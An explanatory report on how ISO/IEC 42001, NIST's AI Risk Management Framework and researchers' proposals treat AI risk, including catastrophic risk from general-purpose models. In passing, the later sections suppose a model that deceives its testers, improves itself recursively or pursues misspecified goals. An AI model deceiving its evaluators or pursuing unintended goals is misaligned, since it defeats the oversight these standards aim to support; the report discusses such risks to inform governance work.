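Expectations were higher for ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard. Late in 2022, Tim McGarr of the British standards body BSI wrote in *How a standard in development (ISO/IEC 42001) can meet collective AI Governance goals* that 50 countries were developing it and that it was expected to become as integral to organisations as ISO 9001 is for quality. The public could comment on the draft until 10 January 2023, and ISO and IEC published the final text on 18 December 2023.

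The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces that text without technical changes. It applies to organisations of any size that provide or use products or services that include AI. Like other management-system standards, it follows the plan-do-check-act cycle.

Planning takes up most of the text. An organisation first decides which of its activities the system will cover and what role it plays, for instance developer or customer. Top management adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibilities. The organisation then sets criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks, and assesses possible consequences for itself, individuals and societies. A separate impact assessment covers how deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect people outside the organisation.

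The organisation then plans how to treat the risks. It chooses safeguards, which the standard calls controls, and compares them with a reference list to check for omissions. It records the result in a "statement of applicability", where it must justify each control it includes or leaves out. Management must approve the plan and accept whatever risk remains.

In the "do" phase, staff carry out the plan and repeat the risk and impact assessments at planned intervals and when significant changes occur. To check the system, the organisation monitors how well it works, has impartial auditors examine it and reports the findings to top management. It must then act on what it has learned. If someone finds that a team released a model without the required tests, the organisation must correct this, look for the cause, find out whether other teams did the same and record the remedy.

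The reference list has 38 controls under nine headings:

- policies
- internal organisation
- resources
- impact assessment
- the life cycle of the AI system
- data
- information for users and others
- responsible use
- suppliers and customers

Some controls could matter a good deal for safety. One calls for a process for people to report concerns about the organisation's part in an AI system, and the accompanying guidance recommends anonymity and protection from reprisals. Another calls for event logs, at least while the system is in use, and a third calls for a plan for informing users of incidents.

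The standard leaves many decisions to the organisation. Under its control on testing, for example, an organisation must define and document its tests and specify criteria for using them. The guidance suggests setting acceptable error rates but gives none. If a system can't meet the criteria, the organisation should reconsider or manage the deficiencies in the system's intended use, performance requirements and effects on people. A company might respond by withdrawing the system, restricting it or, in the worst case, relaxing the requirement.

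### What a certificate shows

An auditor certifying a company under ISO/IEC 42001 checks whether it has a working system for managing risk. The standard does not limit how often a model may give dangerous answers. Suppose two companies sell chatbots that give medical advice. One releases a model only if testers find fewer than one dangerous answer in 100,000, and the other accepts one in 100. If both write down their limits, run their tests, investigate failures and hold audits, both could be certified.

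A company isn't entirely free to choose its criteria. It must commit to meeting applicable requirements, including the law, and consider what customers and other affected people need. If the law sets a limit for medical software and the company ignores it, a competent auditor should notice. In 2022, few such limits existed for the most advanced models. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) makes the related point that the standard covers how an organisation governs AI, while the definition of an unacceptable risk has to come from context, contracts or law.

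Outsiders may also struggle to learn what a certified company has promised. The company has to make its AI policy and necessary controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate". The company also chooses the scope of its certification, so a buyer would need to check whether it covers the product on offer.

Another weakness is that audits can lag behind model changes. A certificate is typically valid for three years, with yearly surveillance audits, according to Dhiman. A developer may replace its main model several times in that period. The developer must repeat its risk assessment after a significant change, but the certifier may not look at the new model's records until the next audit. Millions of people may have used the model by then.

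A certificate still gives a buyer some assurance that somebody is responsible for AI risk, that the company has thought about misuse and that staff have a procedure to follow when things go wrong. Many organisations had none of these in 2022. Certifying the AI system itself would require different rules. In June 2026 the committee was preparing a framework for such schemes, numbered 42007.

### Uptake in 2025 and 2026

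Companies and standards bodies took up ISO/IEC 42001. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced in January 2025 that it had been certified. India had already made the text a national standard, and a European edition followed, although adoption in Europe does not by itself give companies a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. ISO and IEC also published rules for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems, which should make certificates from different auditors easier to compare.

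According to Dhiman, Colorado's original AI Act recognised both ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework as a basis for a legal defence. O'Keefe and colleagues had expected voluntary standards to gain legal effect in this way. But Colorado repealed and replaced the act in 2026, so a company that sought certification for the legal defence may have gained little from it.

Dhiman describes ISO/IEC 42001 as the de facto way to certify that an organisation governs AI well. This is a judgement about its position among competing frameworks and doesn't show how many firms use it. In 2025, ITU found that adoption of formal AI standards in general was still uncommon. There is even less evidence of the standard's effect, since announcements and national adoptions don't show whether certified companies have fewer incidents than others. A fair comparison would be difficult because careful companies are probably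 more likely to seek a certificate.

### Catastrophic risk and general-purpose models

None of the documents in the table was about catastrophic risk. The full text of ISO/IEC 42001 mentions neither catastrophe nor general-purpose models. Its guidance on harm to society comes closest, covering election interference, misinformation, national security and malfunctions that kill people, for example in self-driving cars. Under the standard, organisations should also analyse how people could misuse their systems. A developer could reasonably read this as a reason to test whether a model helps people make biological weapons, but could also skip that test and still follow the text.

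The approach also fits general-purpose models badly, because an organisation has to determine its risks according to the application, context and intended use, and the developer of a large language model can't assess every use separately. The guidance partly addresses this problem. Organisations should consider whether unexpected uses are appropriate, and a supplier can tell customers about a system's limits so that they can deal with the remaining risk. Telling customers about limits works better with a hospital than with an anonymous user who wants to do harm.

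A developer that takes catastrophic risk seriously could still use ISO/IEC 42001, but it would have to write its own safety rule and use the standard's routine for following it. For example, it could decide not to release any model that gives an untrained person substantial help with a pathogen, specify the test, and give someone the authority to stop the release. Internal auditors and outside certifiers could then check whether the company had followed its rule.

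Work on newer systems came later. In June 2026 ISO listed a committee draft of guidance on risks in generative AI, along with early projects on red teaming, the quality of systems that generate text from prompts, and the data an AI incident report should contain. It had already published a document on the controllability of automated AI systems, a subject closer to the fear of losing control.

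## How did NIST write its AI Risk Management Framework?

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is a voluntary guide to identifying, measuring and reducing the risks of AI systems. Congress ordered NIST to write it in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. NIST is part of the US Department of Commerce and does not regulate AI companies. It had already published similar frameworks for cybersecurity and privacy, and it modelled its plan for the AI RMF on them.

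Anyone could send comments on the AI RMF, and NIST decided which ones to adopt. Nobody outside NIST had a vote, whereas national bodies vote on ISO/IEC standards. The project took 18 months, according to Nextgov's *NIST Debuts Long-Anticipated AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), about half as long as a typical ISO/IEC standard takes.

### From a request for information to version 1.0

NIST asked the public for information on 29 July 2021 and held its first workshop on 19–21 October. The first resulting text was NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (2021), an eight-page outline published in December. NIST planned a framework with three parts. A "core" would list activities and results, and "profiles" would apply the core to a particular use, such as hiring. "Implementation tiers" would help an organisation judge and tell others whether it had enough staff, tools and procedures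 for the risks it faced.

NIST released the initial draft of its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) on 17 March, without the tiers. It offered to restore them if people found them helpful, but no later version included them. As a result, the framework has no common scale for rating how well prepared a company is.

NIST held a second workshop on 29–31 March and took public comments until 29 April. It published the second draft of its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) on 18 August, took comments until 29 September and held a third workshop on 18–19 October.

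Alongside the second draft, NIST released part of a Playbook, an online collection of suggested actions for achieving the results in the core. This part covered only two of the four functions, Govern and Map, so people commenting that September couldn't see what NIST would suggest for testing AI systems or responding to the test results.

NIST published the final text, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), on 26 January 2023. Jones Day's *U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology Releases AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) lists the accompanying materials, including the Playbook, a roadmap for further work and a "crosswalk", which is a table that matches the parts of one framework to those of another.

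The core grew from 44 subcategories in the initial draft to 60 in the second and 72 in version 1.0. Each subcategory describes a result that an organisation should achieve.

### One product and the four functions

Suppose a gas supplier rents a language model from another company to run a chatbot that answers customers' messages. Most customers ask about their bills, but occasionally someone writes that they can smell gas.

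The supplier starts with Govern, which covers the whole organisation. Its executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk, and its staff receive training. The company keeps an inventory of its AI systems and plans what to do if the rented model fails and how to retire the chatbot safely.

In Map, the project team studies a particular system and its surroundings. The team writes down what the chatbot is for, who will use it, the limits of the model's knowledge and how people will supervise it. The team then estimates how likely and how serious each harm is. For example, the chatbot might mistake a report of a leak for a complaint about a bill. The team also records how much risk the company will tolerate, such as one missed leak in every 100,000 reports. The company should then know enough to make a first decision about whether to build the chatbot.

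Under Measure, the team chooses tests, beginning with the most serious risks. It could send the chatbot thousands of invented leak reports, some misspelt or in poor English. NIST wants people who did not build the system to take part in regular assessments. The chatbot should also fail safely, for example by passing to a person any message it can't interpret. If the team can't measure a risk, it documents that. Testing continues after the launch, because customers will write things the testers didn't think of.

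In the last function, Manage, managers use the results to decide whether the project should go ahead and what to do about each important risk. They can reduce the risk, transfer it (for instance to an insurer), avoid it or accept it. NIST also tells organisations to consider alternatives that don't involve AI. The gas supplier might find that a simple filter that sends every message containing the word "smell" to the emergency line works better than any improvement to the chatbot. Somebody must have the responsibility and the means to switch the chatbot off. The company also tells affected people about errors and monitors the rented model, since an update by its owner could change how the chatbot behaves.

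Most organisations would go through the functions in roughly this order and then repeat them, but NIST does not require this order. An organisation may also use only some of the subcategories.

The results are general. For example, one subcategory of Map is "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." As under ISO/IEC 42001, the gas supplier could achieve this result with either a strict limit or a lax one.

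### How the wording on catastrophic risk changed

The concept paper's passage on catastrophic risk came almost word for word from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. In its 2021 response to NIST's request for information, the institute said that evaluating long-term, improbable, systemic and severe effects was one of the greatest challenges. It wanted NIST to address "catastrophic or even existential risks to society" by emphasising the combined risk from many improbable but severe effects, and by stressing the need to align ever more powerful "advanced or general" AI systems.

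NIST kept both ideas in the concept paper but toned them down. It removed "existential", and the phrase became "costly outcomes or catastrophic risks to society". It also removed "general" from the description of advanced systems, and two uses of "proactively". The paper still included "the need to ensure the alignment of ever more powerful advanced AI systems", so a central concern of long-term safety researchers was now in a US government agency's official plan.

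In *FLI Response to NIST Concept Paper* (2022), the Future of Life Institute thanked NIST for the passage that the institute had largely supplied. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) supported the same passage in its *Response to NIST AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* and pointed out that leading AI companies and the British government had voiced similar concerns.

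The initial draft, three months later, left out the passage without explanation. The body of the draft did not mention catastrophic risk or aligning advanced systems. NIST kept only a milder remark that some risks are latent or improbable in the short term and may grow as AI systems evolve. The draft's paragraph on safety gave factories and roads as examples. NIST did add that some systems may pose unacceptable risks, and that people should then ask whether to build them at all. GovAI, a research organisation in Oxford, asked for more emphasis on catastrophic risks, and researchers at UC Berkeley sent comments at every stage.

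NIST reintroduced the subject of catastrophic risk in its second draft, in August. In the concept paper it had only told readers what to consider, but now it advised that where an AI system presents the highest risk, including where "catastrophic risks are present", development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until people have sufficiently mitigated the risks. This also went further than the concept paper by covering development as well as release. A laboratory following this advice would have to stop work on a dangerous model even if it had no plans to sell it.

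NIST did not restore the other half of the original passage. Neither the second draft nor the main text of version 1.0 discusses aligning ever more powerful systems. NIST also dropped the emphasis on adding up many improbable dangers, but kept a neutral statement that AI risks can be long-term or short-term, likely or unlikely, and high-impact or low-impact.

NIST edited the instruction to stop once more for version 1.0, and the changes pull in different directions:

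- The second draft began "In some cases", and version 1.0 begins "In cases". NIST thus removed a word that had let readers assume there were exceptions.
- "The highest risk" became "unacceptable negative risk levels", with catastrophic risk as one example. A company can no longer argue that a catastrophic risk is acceptable to it, at least if it reads the sentence literally.
- Work may resume once the risks are sufficiently "managed", where the draft had "mitigated". This is looser, since accepting a risk is one of the responses that NIST lists under Manage.

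NIST does not explain in this passage what makes a risk catastrophic or when such a risk is "present". If a developer estimated a one-in-a-thousand chance that its next model would help someone cause an epidemic, readers could disagree about whether a catastrophic risk was present and work had to stop, or the danger was remote and work could continue. The concept paper had described improbable disasters as especially hard to evaluate, so NIST knew about this difficulty and did not resolve it.

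The instruction is also easy to miss. It appears in an introductory chapter on setting priorities, and none of the 72 subcategories repeats it. A company that uses only the core's tables would find a step for deciding whether a project should proceed, but no condition under which it must not.

Three other changes matter for severe risks. In the initial draft, one subcategory of Map was that a system's benefits outweigh its risks, ideally as judged by an independent third party. In version 1.0, organisations only have to examine and document benefits and costs. But NIST also added a subcategory on responding to previously unknown risks and made clear that someone must be responsible for deactivating a system that misbehaves. Both additions would be useful if a model turned out to have a dangerous ability that nobody had tested for.

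### What commenters wanted from the drafts

Some commenters thought NIST focused too much on harm. In the second draft, NIST wrote that AI can amplify or perpetuate unfair outcomes. One commenter wanted to limit this sentence to AI "without proper controls" and add another saying that AI with proper controls could fix such outcomes. Version 1.0 has both sentences in nearly this form, but NIST wrote that AI can "mitigate and manage" unfair outcomes, not that it can fix them.

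The same commenter called another passage alarmist. NIST had written that biased AI can do damage at a speed and scale far beyond traditional discrimination. The commenter found this debatable, given how much people have discriminated without computers. In version 1.0, NIST dropped the comparison and wrote that AI systems can "potentially" increase the speed and scale of bias.

A third suggestion concerned who is responsible when one company trains a model and thousands of others build products on it. The commenter proposed text saying that the developer of a pre-trained model may see risks differently from the company that uses it, and that the company using the model is responsible for making the resulting system trustworthy. NIST adopted the first point almost verbatim but replaced the second, writing that everyone involved shares the responsibility. This is vaguer than the proposal, but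 it leaves model developers with part of the responsibility.

Other comments were more technical. Chris McClean annotated both drafts for Avanade, an IT consultancy. In his notes on the second draft, he objected that "privacy-enhanced" sounds like a marketing slogan and that accountability belongs to people, not software. NIST kept both terms. He also pointed out that priorities should depend on how large a risk is, not on how much risk a company will tolerate. In version 1.0, NIST moved its advice on priorities, including the instruction to stop, from the section on risk tolerance to the one on setting priorities. Other people may have made the same point, so McClean's comment may not have caused the change.

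His most important objection was to the advice that companies handle AI risks together with their other business risks. In a note on the initial draft, he warned that companies would then tend to protect their own assets and processes before users or the public. He was right to worry, for the same reason that ISO 31000's definition of risk can lead a company to neglect harm to strangers. NIST kept the advice in version 1.0, although that version also lists harm to people, society and the environment among the things organisations should consider.

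The comments show that NIST sometimes adopted well-drafted proposals almost unchanged, whether they came from a campaign group or from someone worried about the progress of AI products. NIST could also remove the adopted text in the next version, as it did with the passage on alignment.

### Why NIST set no limit on risk

The main criticism of the AI RMF is that it is voluntary and that those who follow it set their own risk tolerance. A developer could carefully carry out all four functions, conclude that its model has a small chance of causing a disaster, and decide that this risk is tolerable. Continuing would conflict only with the framework's sentence about ceasing work, which no one would enforce.

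NIST gives several reasons for leaving the limit open. The acceptable level of risk depends heavily on the application, so a system that recommends films shouldn't have the same limit as one that sets doses of medicine. Tolerances also change as laws and social norms change, and organisations differ in their priorities and resources. NIST wants organisations to use any limit that a regulator or industry has already set, and to define a "reasonable" tolerance themselves only where none exists.

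Setting a maximum failure rate would also have been impractical because, as NIST acknowledges, experts do not agree on robust, verifiable ways to measure AI risk, and laboratory results may not hold in the real world. NIST concedes that a risk management framework may not be usable in some contexts until people resolve the difficulties of specifying tolerances. McClean found this unhelpful and suggested giving readers simple guidance on how to set a tolerance.

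These reasons are convincing against a single limit for all AI, since the guide has to serve both film websites and hospitals. But they don't explain why NIST couldn't have set limits for a few extreme cases, and they are especially weak for catastrophic risk. NIST defines risk tolerance as an organisation's "readiness to bear the risk in order to achieve its objectives". The gas supplier does bear some of the risk of a missed leak, since it could face lawsuits and lose customers. But a company's readiness to bear risk is the wrong measure for a pandemic, because nearly all the victims would be people who had no part in the decision and no share in the profits.

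The decision to make the framework voluntary is easier to defend, because Congress had asked for guidance and NIST had no power to issue binding rules. Guidance is also quicker to revise than a regulation. But NIST acknowledged that using the framework alone will not give an organisation the right incentives, which have to come from senior leaders and perhaps from a change of culture across an industry. A voluntary document is unlikely to create those incentives at an AI company whose leaders feel pressed to release a model before their rivals do.

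It is also hard to tell whether the framework has made AI systems safer. In version 1.0, NIST promised to develop ways to evaluate the framework's effectiveness and encouraged users to check for themselves in the meantime.

### Profiles, state laws and the revision

ChatGPT came out about eight weeks before version 1.0, too late to have much effect on the text. NIST covered generative AI in a separate profile, published in July 2024. One of the twelve risks in the profile is that models could make it easier to obtain information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which is far more specific than anything about catastrophe in the framework itself.

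In *Comments on NIST AI RMF* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, asked NIST to add a category for misalignment to the draft profile, but the final list again did not include one.

State legislators gave the voluntary framework some legal weight. Colorado passed an act that offered a legal defence for following the AI RMF, but has since replaced it. A Texas law of 2025 contains a similar defence for a company that discovers a violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the generative AI profile or another recognised framework. Such laws give companies a reason to use NIST's documents, but NIST lets users pick whichever subcategories suit them, so a judge would have to decide how many a company can skip and still comply.

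NIST had planned to review the framework with formal public input by 2028, but in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. This would affect at least one whole category of Govern, the one on workforce diversity. The instruction does not concern catastrophic risk, so the sentence about ceasing development could stay unchanged. RiskTemplate's *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026), a guide for companies, reported that no version 1.1 had come out by late March 2026 and predicted that the four functions would stay. In June, NIST's website still described version 1.0 as under revision.

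In April 2026, NIST published a concept note for an AI RMF profile on critical infrastructure, which Tech Jack Solutions describes as guidance for energy, water and transport operators. NIST also released a draft on AI and cybersecurity in December 2025, according to the National Law Review, but that draft is part of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, not the AI RMF.

The newest draft covers measurement, which was the weakest part of the 2022 work. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a four-stage method, the "TEVV-Athlon", for organisations to design their own evaluations of AI systems. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. NIST (2026) took comments on the draft from 7 August to 6 October. The method could help the gas supplier decide how to test whether its chatbot misses leaks. But each organisation bases the assessment on its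 own objectives, so two companies could still test similar products in quite different ways.

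## How did researchers try to write catastrophic risk into standards?

NIST advised companies to stop work on an AI system when "catastrophic risks are present", but it didn't explain how to find such a risk or judge its size. In *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023), four researchers at UC Berkeley tried to supply these instructions by drafting passages for NIST to copy into its framework. They published the first version in June 2022, revised it by September to match NIST's second draft, and revised it again in February 2023, a month after NIST released version 1.0 of the framework.

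NIST had signalled in its concept paper and workshops that it was open to addressing catastrophic risk, but it wanted guidance developers could act on, not high-level principles. Barrett and colleagues assumed NIST might lack the resources to write such guidance in depth, so they wrote it themselves. This was a sensible plan if NIST was short of staff and time, but it would achieve much less if NIST had left the subject out because companies disliked it or because officials thought there was too little evidence.

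### Which ideas counted as ready

The researchers separated ideas that NIST could use at once from ideas that needed more work. They set ten tests for the first group, and five of these did the most to shape the result:

- Actionable. A developer must be able to understand and use the guidance without unreasonable costs or limits on beneficial products. The researchers asked reviewers and trial users to check this.
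- Compatible. The guidance must fit the risk management that businesses and agencies already do, as well as other standards, including drafts such as ISO/IEC 42001.
- Checkable. If nobody can measure a risk yet, an auditor must at least be able to confirm from documents that the company followed the practice.
- Separable. NIST must be able to reject one item without damaging the others.
- Safe to leave in force. The guidance must be unlikely to do more harm than good if people still use it in ten years.

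Ten years was a cautious choice. NIST had updated its Cybersecurity Framework after four years, and ISO normally reviews its standards every five.

The tests made the guidance easy for NIST to accept, but they also excluded most measures that would have constrained a developer. A fixed limit on a model's abilities would probably have failed the cost test, and it might have looked absurd after a few years. A list of questions for a company to consider passes all five tests easily. The checkability test is also weak, because a company can document a meeting about misuse without considering the misuse that matters.

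### The four pieces of guidance

Developers normally describe what their system is for. Barrett and colleagues wanted them also to list what else people might do with it, whether useful or harmful. They counted accidents as misuse, so the list would include a customer relying on a chatbot for advice it can't give as well as deliberate misuse such as fraud. A team can find such cases by red teaming, by working out who might attack the system and how, or by consulting catalogues of known attacks. For each case, it records whether someone would attack the system or use it to attack someone else. Security staff help identify harmful uses, and marketing staff help identify beneficial ones. The team looks for misuses again at every major stage of the system's life and at least once a year. Managers then decide which uses to forbid and which need special precautions.

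The guidance on impact assessment widens the range of harms that a company looks for, including damage to critical infrastructure, national security, democratic institutions and the environment. The company should consider unlikely scenarios too, as well as those whose probability nobody can estimate yet. For very powerful or general systems, it should consider whether its answers would change if it looked beyond the next year. It should also decide in advance which events would make it reassess the risks, such as a safeguard failing or much more powerful AI arriving earlier than expected.

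Barrett and colleagues gave companies a selfish reason to consider large harms to society, which can come back to the company as lost sales, a damaged reputation or lawsuits. This argument is persuasive for a scandal or a regional power cut, but much less so for the worst cases, because a company can't lose more than everything it owns, however many people die.

The section on human rights draws on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the United Nations' guiding principles for business. The company considers how its system could affect particular rights. For example, biased data might lead to unequal treatment, or a government might use the system to spy on its citizens. The company should then prevent or reduce the harm, track whether its response works, and give people a way to complain and obtain a remedy. Although the link to catastrophe is not obvious, the researchers included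 human rights partly because many companies already assessed their effects on them. They also pointed out that disasters often hit disadvantaged people hardest. Lawyers had also spent decades working out what terms such as "privacy" and "non-discrimination" mean.

Finally, the researchers wanted a company to tell customers and other affected people, by the time of deployment, which risk factors it had identified, including those that could lead to catastrophe. The company should leave out details of misuse that would help an attacker. If an incident occurs, it should report what happened and how severe the harm was, using the categories of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures.

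### The impact scale

Barrett and colleagues took their scale for rating possible harm from SP 800-30, NIST's 2012 guide to assessing information-security risks. It has five levels.

| Rating | Expected effect | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | Multiple severe or catastrophic effects | Several of the effects listed under "high" |
| High | A severe or catastrophic effect | The organisation can't perform a primary function; major damage or financial loss; deaths or life-threatening injuries |
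| Moderate | A serious effect | Primary functions continue but work significantly less well; significant damage or financial loss; significant harm to people, but no deaths or life-threatening injuries |
| Low | A limited effect | Primary functions work noticeably less well; minor damage, financial loss or harm to people |
| Very low | A negligible effect | None given |

At every level, the effect may fall on the organisation, on individuals, on other organisations, or on "the Nation or society as a whole". The words "or society as a whole" are an addition to NIST's text. The researchers' only other change was to list, under "high", factors that could lead to severe or catastrophic consequences for society:

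- The same weakness could cause failures in several critical services at once.
- Harms could accumulate or compound across a society, for example if the same bias affects a large part of the population.
- The system could have many high-impact uses or misuses beyond its original purpose, as a large language model does, or could help to improve the most advanced AI systems repeatedly.
- A badly specified goal could cause great harm.

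The second factor drew on the Future of Life Institute's description of how risks build up. An event that is unlikely in any one year may become fairly likely over a long period. At 1% a year, for example, the chance of at least one occurrence in 20 years is about 18%. NIST had dropped from its framework the institute's emphasis on combining many improbable dangers, so the scale was a way to bring part of it back.

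Using NIST's own scale also helped tactically, because nobody could object that the word "catastrophic" was new to NIST's guidance. But the precedent is weaker than it looks, because under SP 800-30 a major financial loss for one organisation is an example of a "severe or catastrophic" effect. People who worry about engineered pandemics use the word to mean something very different.

This causes a problem at the top of the scale. A factory fire that kills two workers and ruins the owner could be rated "very high", and so could the collapse of a country's power supply. The researchers knew that a coarse scale hides such differences, so for the most general AI systems they suggested also estimating the number of deaths or the years of healthy life lost. A company could then see that one scenario was thousands of times worse than another with the same rating.

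The scale also leaves out probability, so a company has to estimate it separately, which is often the harder task for events that have never happened.

### From a misuse list to a decision

Suppose a company in 2022 has trained a large language model and plans to sell access to it for writing advertisements. Customers' software would send text to the model through an interface and receive replies. The model would stay on the company's computers, so the company could watch for misuse and cut off a customer.

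The team starts with other useful applications, such as summarising reports or tutoring children. It then lists misuses:

- A criminal generates thousands of convincing scam emails.
- A political group floods social media with fake news.
- An attacker uses carefully chosen questions to extract personal details from the training data.
- A nurse who means no harm asks for the dose of a drug and gets a wrong answer.

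The team might rate the scams "moderate", since victims would lose money but probably not their lives. It would rate a wrong answer to the nurse's question "high", because a wrong dose can kill a patient. Using the factors that the researchers added to the scale, the team would then notice a danger missing from its list, a flaw in the model that is shared by every hospital, bank and emergency service that builds on it. The team would rate this danger "very high".

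Next, the company chooses its precautions. It could forbid scams in its terms of use, limit how much text a new customer can generate, and monitor accounts for suspicious patterns. It could ban medical uses or require a clinician to check every answer. To guard against a shared flaw, it could turn away hospitals and emergency services until it has done more testing, or accept them only if they have a backup that works without the model. It could also start with a few customers and expand gradually.

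The guidance gives the company little help in deciding whether to launch, because Barrett and colleagues did not say which rating should stop a launch. The company could rate a possible failure "very high", decide that its precautions make the failure unlikely enough, and go ahead. It would then tell customers about the remaining risks and review its assessment within a year. NIST's advice to stop would apply only if the company concluded that a catastrophic risk was "present".

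OpenAI had already taken several of these steps. It listed possible misuses of GPT-2 when it announced the model in 2019, and Barrett and colleagues write that this list apparently influenced which uses OpenAI prohibited for GPT-3. It also released GPT-2 in stages and offered GPT-3 through an interface. Meta gave full access to its OPT-175B model only to researchers, for noncommercial work. Basing the guidance on leading companies' existing practices kept it practical, but those companies would have had little to change, and their use of a practice didn't prove that it prevented harm.

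### What Barrett and colleagues postponed

The researchers left three measurements for later because they thought each needed more research. One was objective specification, or how well a system's goals match what its designers intend. A social media company might set its recommendation software to maximise the time people spend on the site, and find that the software promotes extremist videos. A team can list the bad behaviour an objective might reward, but the list doesn't measure how well the objective matches the designers' intent.

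The researchers also wanted to measure generality, the range of tasks a system can do. Ideally, a quick, cheap test would identify the few very general systems, and only those would be examined closely. Researchers wanted a way to assess recursive improvement too, in which an AI system improves its own abilities, for example by rewriting the code used to train it. DeepMind had raised this possibility in its 2022 paper on AlphaCode, a system that writes software.

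All three concerns already appear in the impact scale as warning signs. A company could therefore record that its model might be able to improve itself, but it had no agreed way to find out how much the model could improve.

The largest postponed item was a profile applying NIST's framework to general-purpose AI, meaning models that people can adapt to many tasks. Barrett and colleagues divided AI systems into a few large general-purpose models, products built on those models, and many small systems with narrow purposes. The profile would place most of its demands on the developers of the large models. Small companies with narrow products could ignore it, which addressed the objection that rules about catastrophe would burden the whole industry.

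The researchers sketched what such a profile might contain, and their sketch is much more specific than the guidance they considered ready. Some of the suggestions were:

- Increase the computing power used to train the most advanced models by no more than about three times at each step, and test the new model after each one.
- Install a switch that can shut down the data centre immediately, if possible before training begins.
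- Give a system only the information, communication channels and powers that it needs.
- Do not build advanced agents that could cause physical harm if there is a substantial chance that they have the wrong goals and nobody can reliably detect or prevent this.

The limit on growth is meant to reveal new abilities while they are still weak. If a model trained with three times as much computing power shows early signs that it can deceive its testers, the developer can investigate before training one with a hundred times as much. GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as GPT-2, but the researchers thought even a doubling called for especially thorough testing. An auditor could use training records to check whether a company had followed the limit. But if only one company followed it, that company would have to pay for extra training runs and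 tests while its rivals went straight to the larger model.

Some of the ideas would be outdated by now. The researchers suggested keeping the most advanced models away from web forms, but companies now sell agents that fill them in. This could mean that the researchers were right to postpone detailed rules, or that the industry went ahead with something they had good reason to call risky.

NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI contains no measure of generality. Before it came out, Berkeley researchers, including Barrett, published an *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile* for general-purpose AI and foundation models in November 2023, followed by version 1.1 in January 2025. They went through NIST's subcategories and marked some of the steps as a minimum for developers of these models, including setting limits on unacceptable risk, using red teams to look for dangerous abilities, and checking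 the results before deciding whether to continue. The Berkeley profile is voluntary, and developers set the limits themselves.

Companies made more progress on recursive improvement than standards bodies did. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind later included thresholds for AI that automates or accelerates AI research in their own safety policies. Objective specification has proved harder. A developer can test whether a model deceives people in a particular situation, but passing that test doesn't show that the model has the right goals in untested situations.

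### What GovAI and the Federation of American Scientists asked for

Other researchers sent NIST requests instead of finished guidance. In April 2022, Schuett and Anderljung (2022) submitted *Comments on the Initial Draft of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework* on behalf of GovAI. They called the lack of any discussion of catastrophic risks to society the draft's most important gap. They asked NIST to restore the passage it had deleted from the concept paper and to write or commission guidance on assessing such risks. Barrett and colleagues published guidance of this kind two months later.

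Schuett and Anderljung proposed making misuse a separate category of risk, since someone could use drug-discovery software to find new poisons. They also wanted a new guiding principle on aligning AI systems with human values and intentions. They acknowledged that "human values" would be difficult to turn into instructions, and thought it more practical for companies to align systems with the intentions of their users or operators. Alignment with intentions is easier to test, but it doesn't prevent misuse by users with bad intentions, so the separate misuse category would still have been necessary.

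Their most practical proposal was an internal audit, in which independent staff within each company would check whether the framework had improved the company's handling of risk. They worried that companies would otherwise comply only superficially, especially when planning for unlikely disasters. They also urged NIST to keep its advice that people should ask whether to build a dangerous system at all. A company that has already spent heavily on a model will be tempted to release it even if it is unsafe.

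The Federation of American Scientists, a non-profit founded in 1945 to address national security, commented on the second draft and on the first version of the Playbook. It wanted NIST to rename the section on safety "Safety & Value Alignment" and explain the term. It also warned that thieves could cause a catastrophe by stealing a high-risk system, and recommended stronger cybersecurity for such systems.

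NIST had told companies to estimate the likelihood of harm from sources such as earlier uses of similar systems and public reports of incidents. This works for a spam filter, but the Federation's best point was that it will underestimate the risk from an advanced model, which may develop abilities that no earlier model had. The Federation suggested that companies without relevant data set an upper bound on the possible harm, for example by limiting a system's influence until they can guarantee a low enough risk.

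A company could follow this recommendation by giving a new model to 500 testers before offering it to millions of people. If the model gives bad financial advice, only those 500 people can lose money. The method fails when a single user can do enormous damage, as with a model that explains how to make a dangerous virus. The company would then have to restrict what the model can do or choose its testers carefully.

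The Federation also asked NIST for guidance on whether to deploy a system when catastrophic risks may be present, and recommended the paper by Barrett and colleagues as a resource. The paper does not fully meet that need because it has no rule for when to stop.

### Traces in version 1.0 and the Playbook

The Berkeley group sent NIST comments four times between September 2021 and September 2022. The last of these, UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022), proposed exact changes of wording, so readers can compare its requests with the final text. The table also includes requests from the other two groups.

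| Request | Made by | Result in version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the advice to stop when catastrophic risks are present | UC Berkeley | Kept, with some changes |
| Consider beneficial uses beyond the intended one | UC Berkeley | "Potentially beneficial uses" appears in the core |
| Include misuse in the core's steps for identifying uses and impacts | UC Berkeley | Not adopted in those steps |
| Plan responses to all identified risks, not only the most significant | UC Berkeley | Covers risks "deemed high priority" |
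| Add alignment with human values or intentions | Schuett and Anderljung, Federation of American Scientists | Not adopted as a principle or in the safety section |
| Set an upper bound on harm where data are lacking | Federation of American Scientists | Not adopted in the step on likelihood and magnitude |
| Update the framework every year or two | Schuett and Anderljung, Federation of American Scientists | Formal review due by 2028 |

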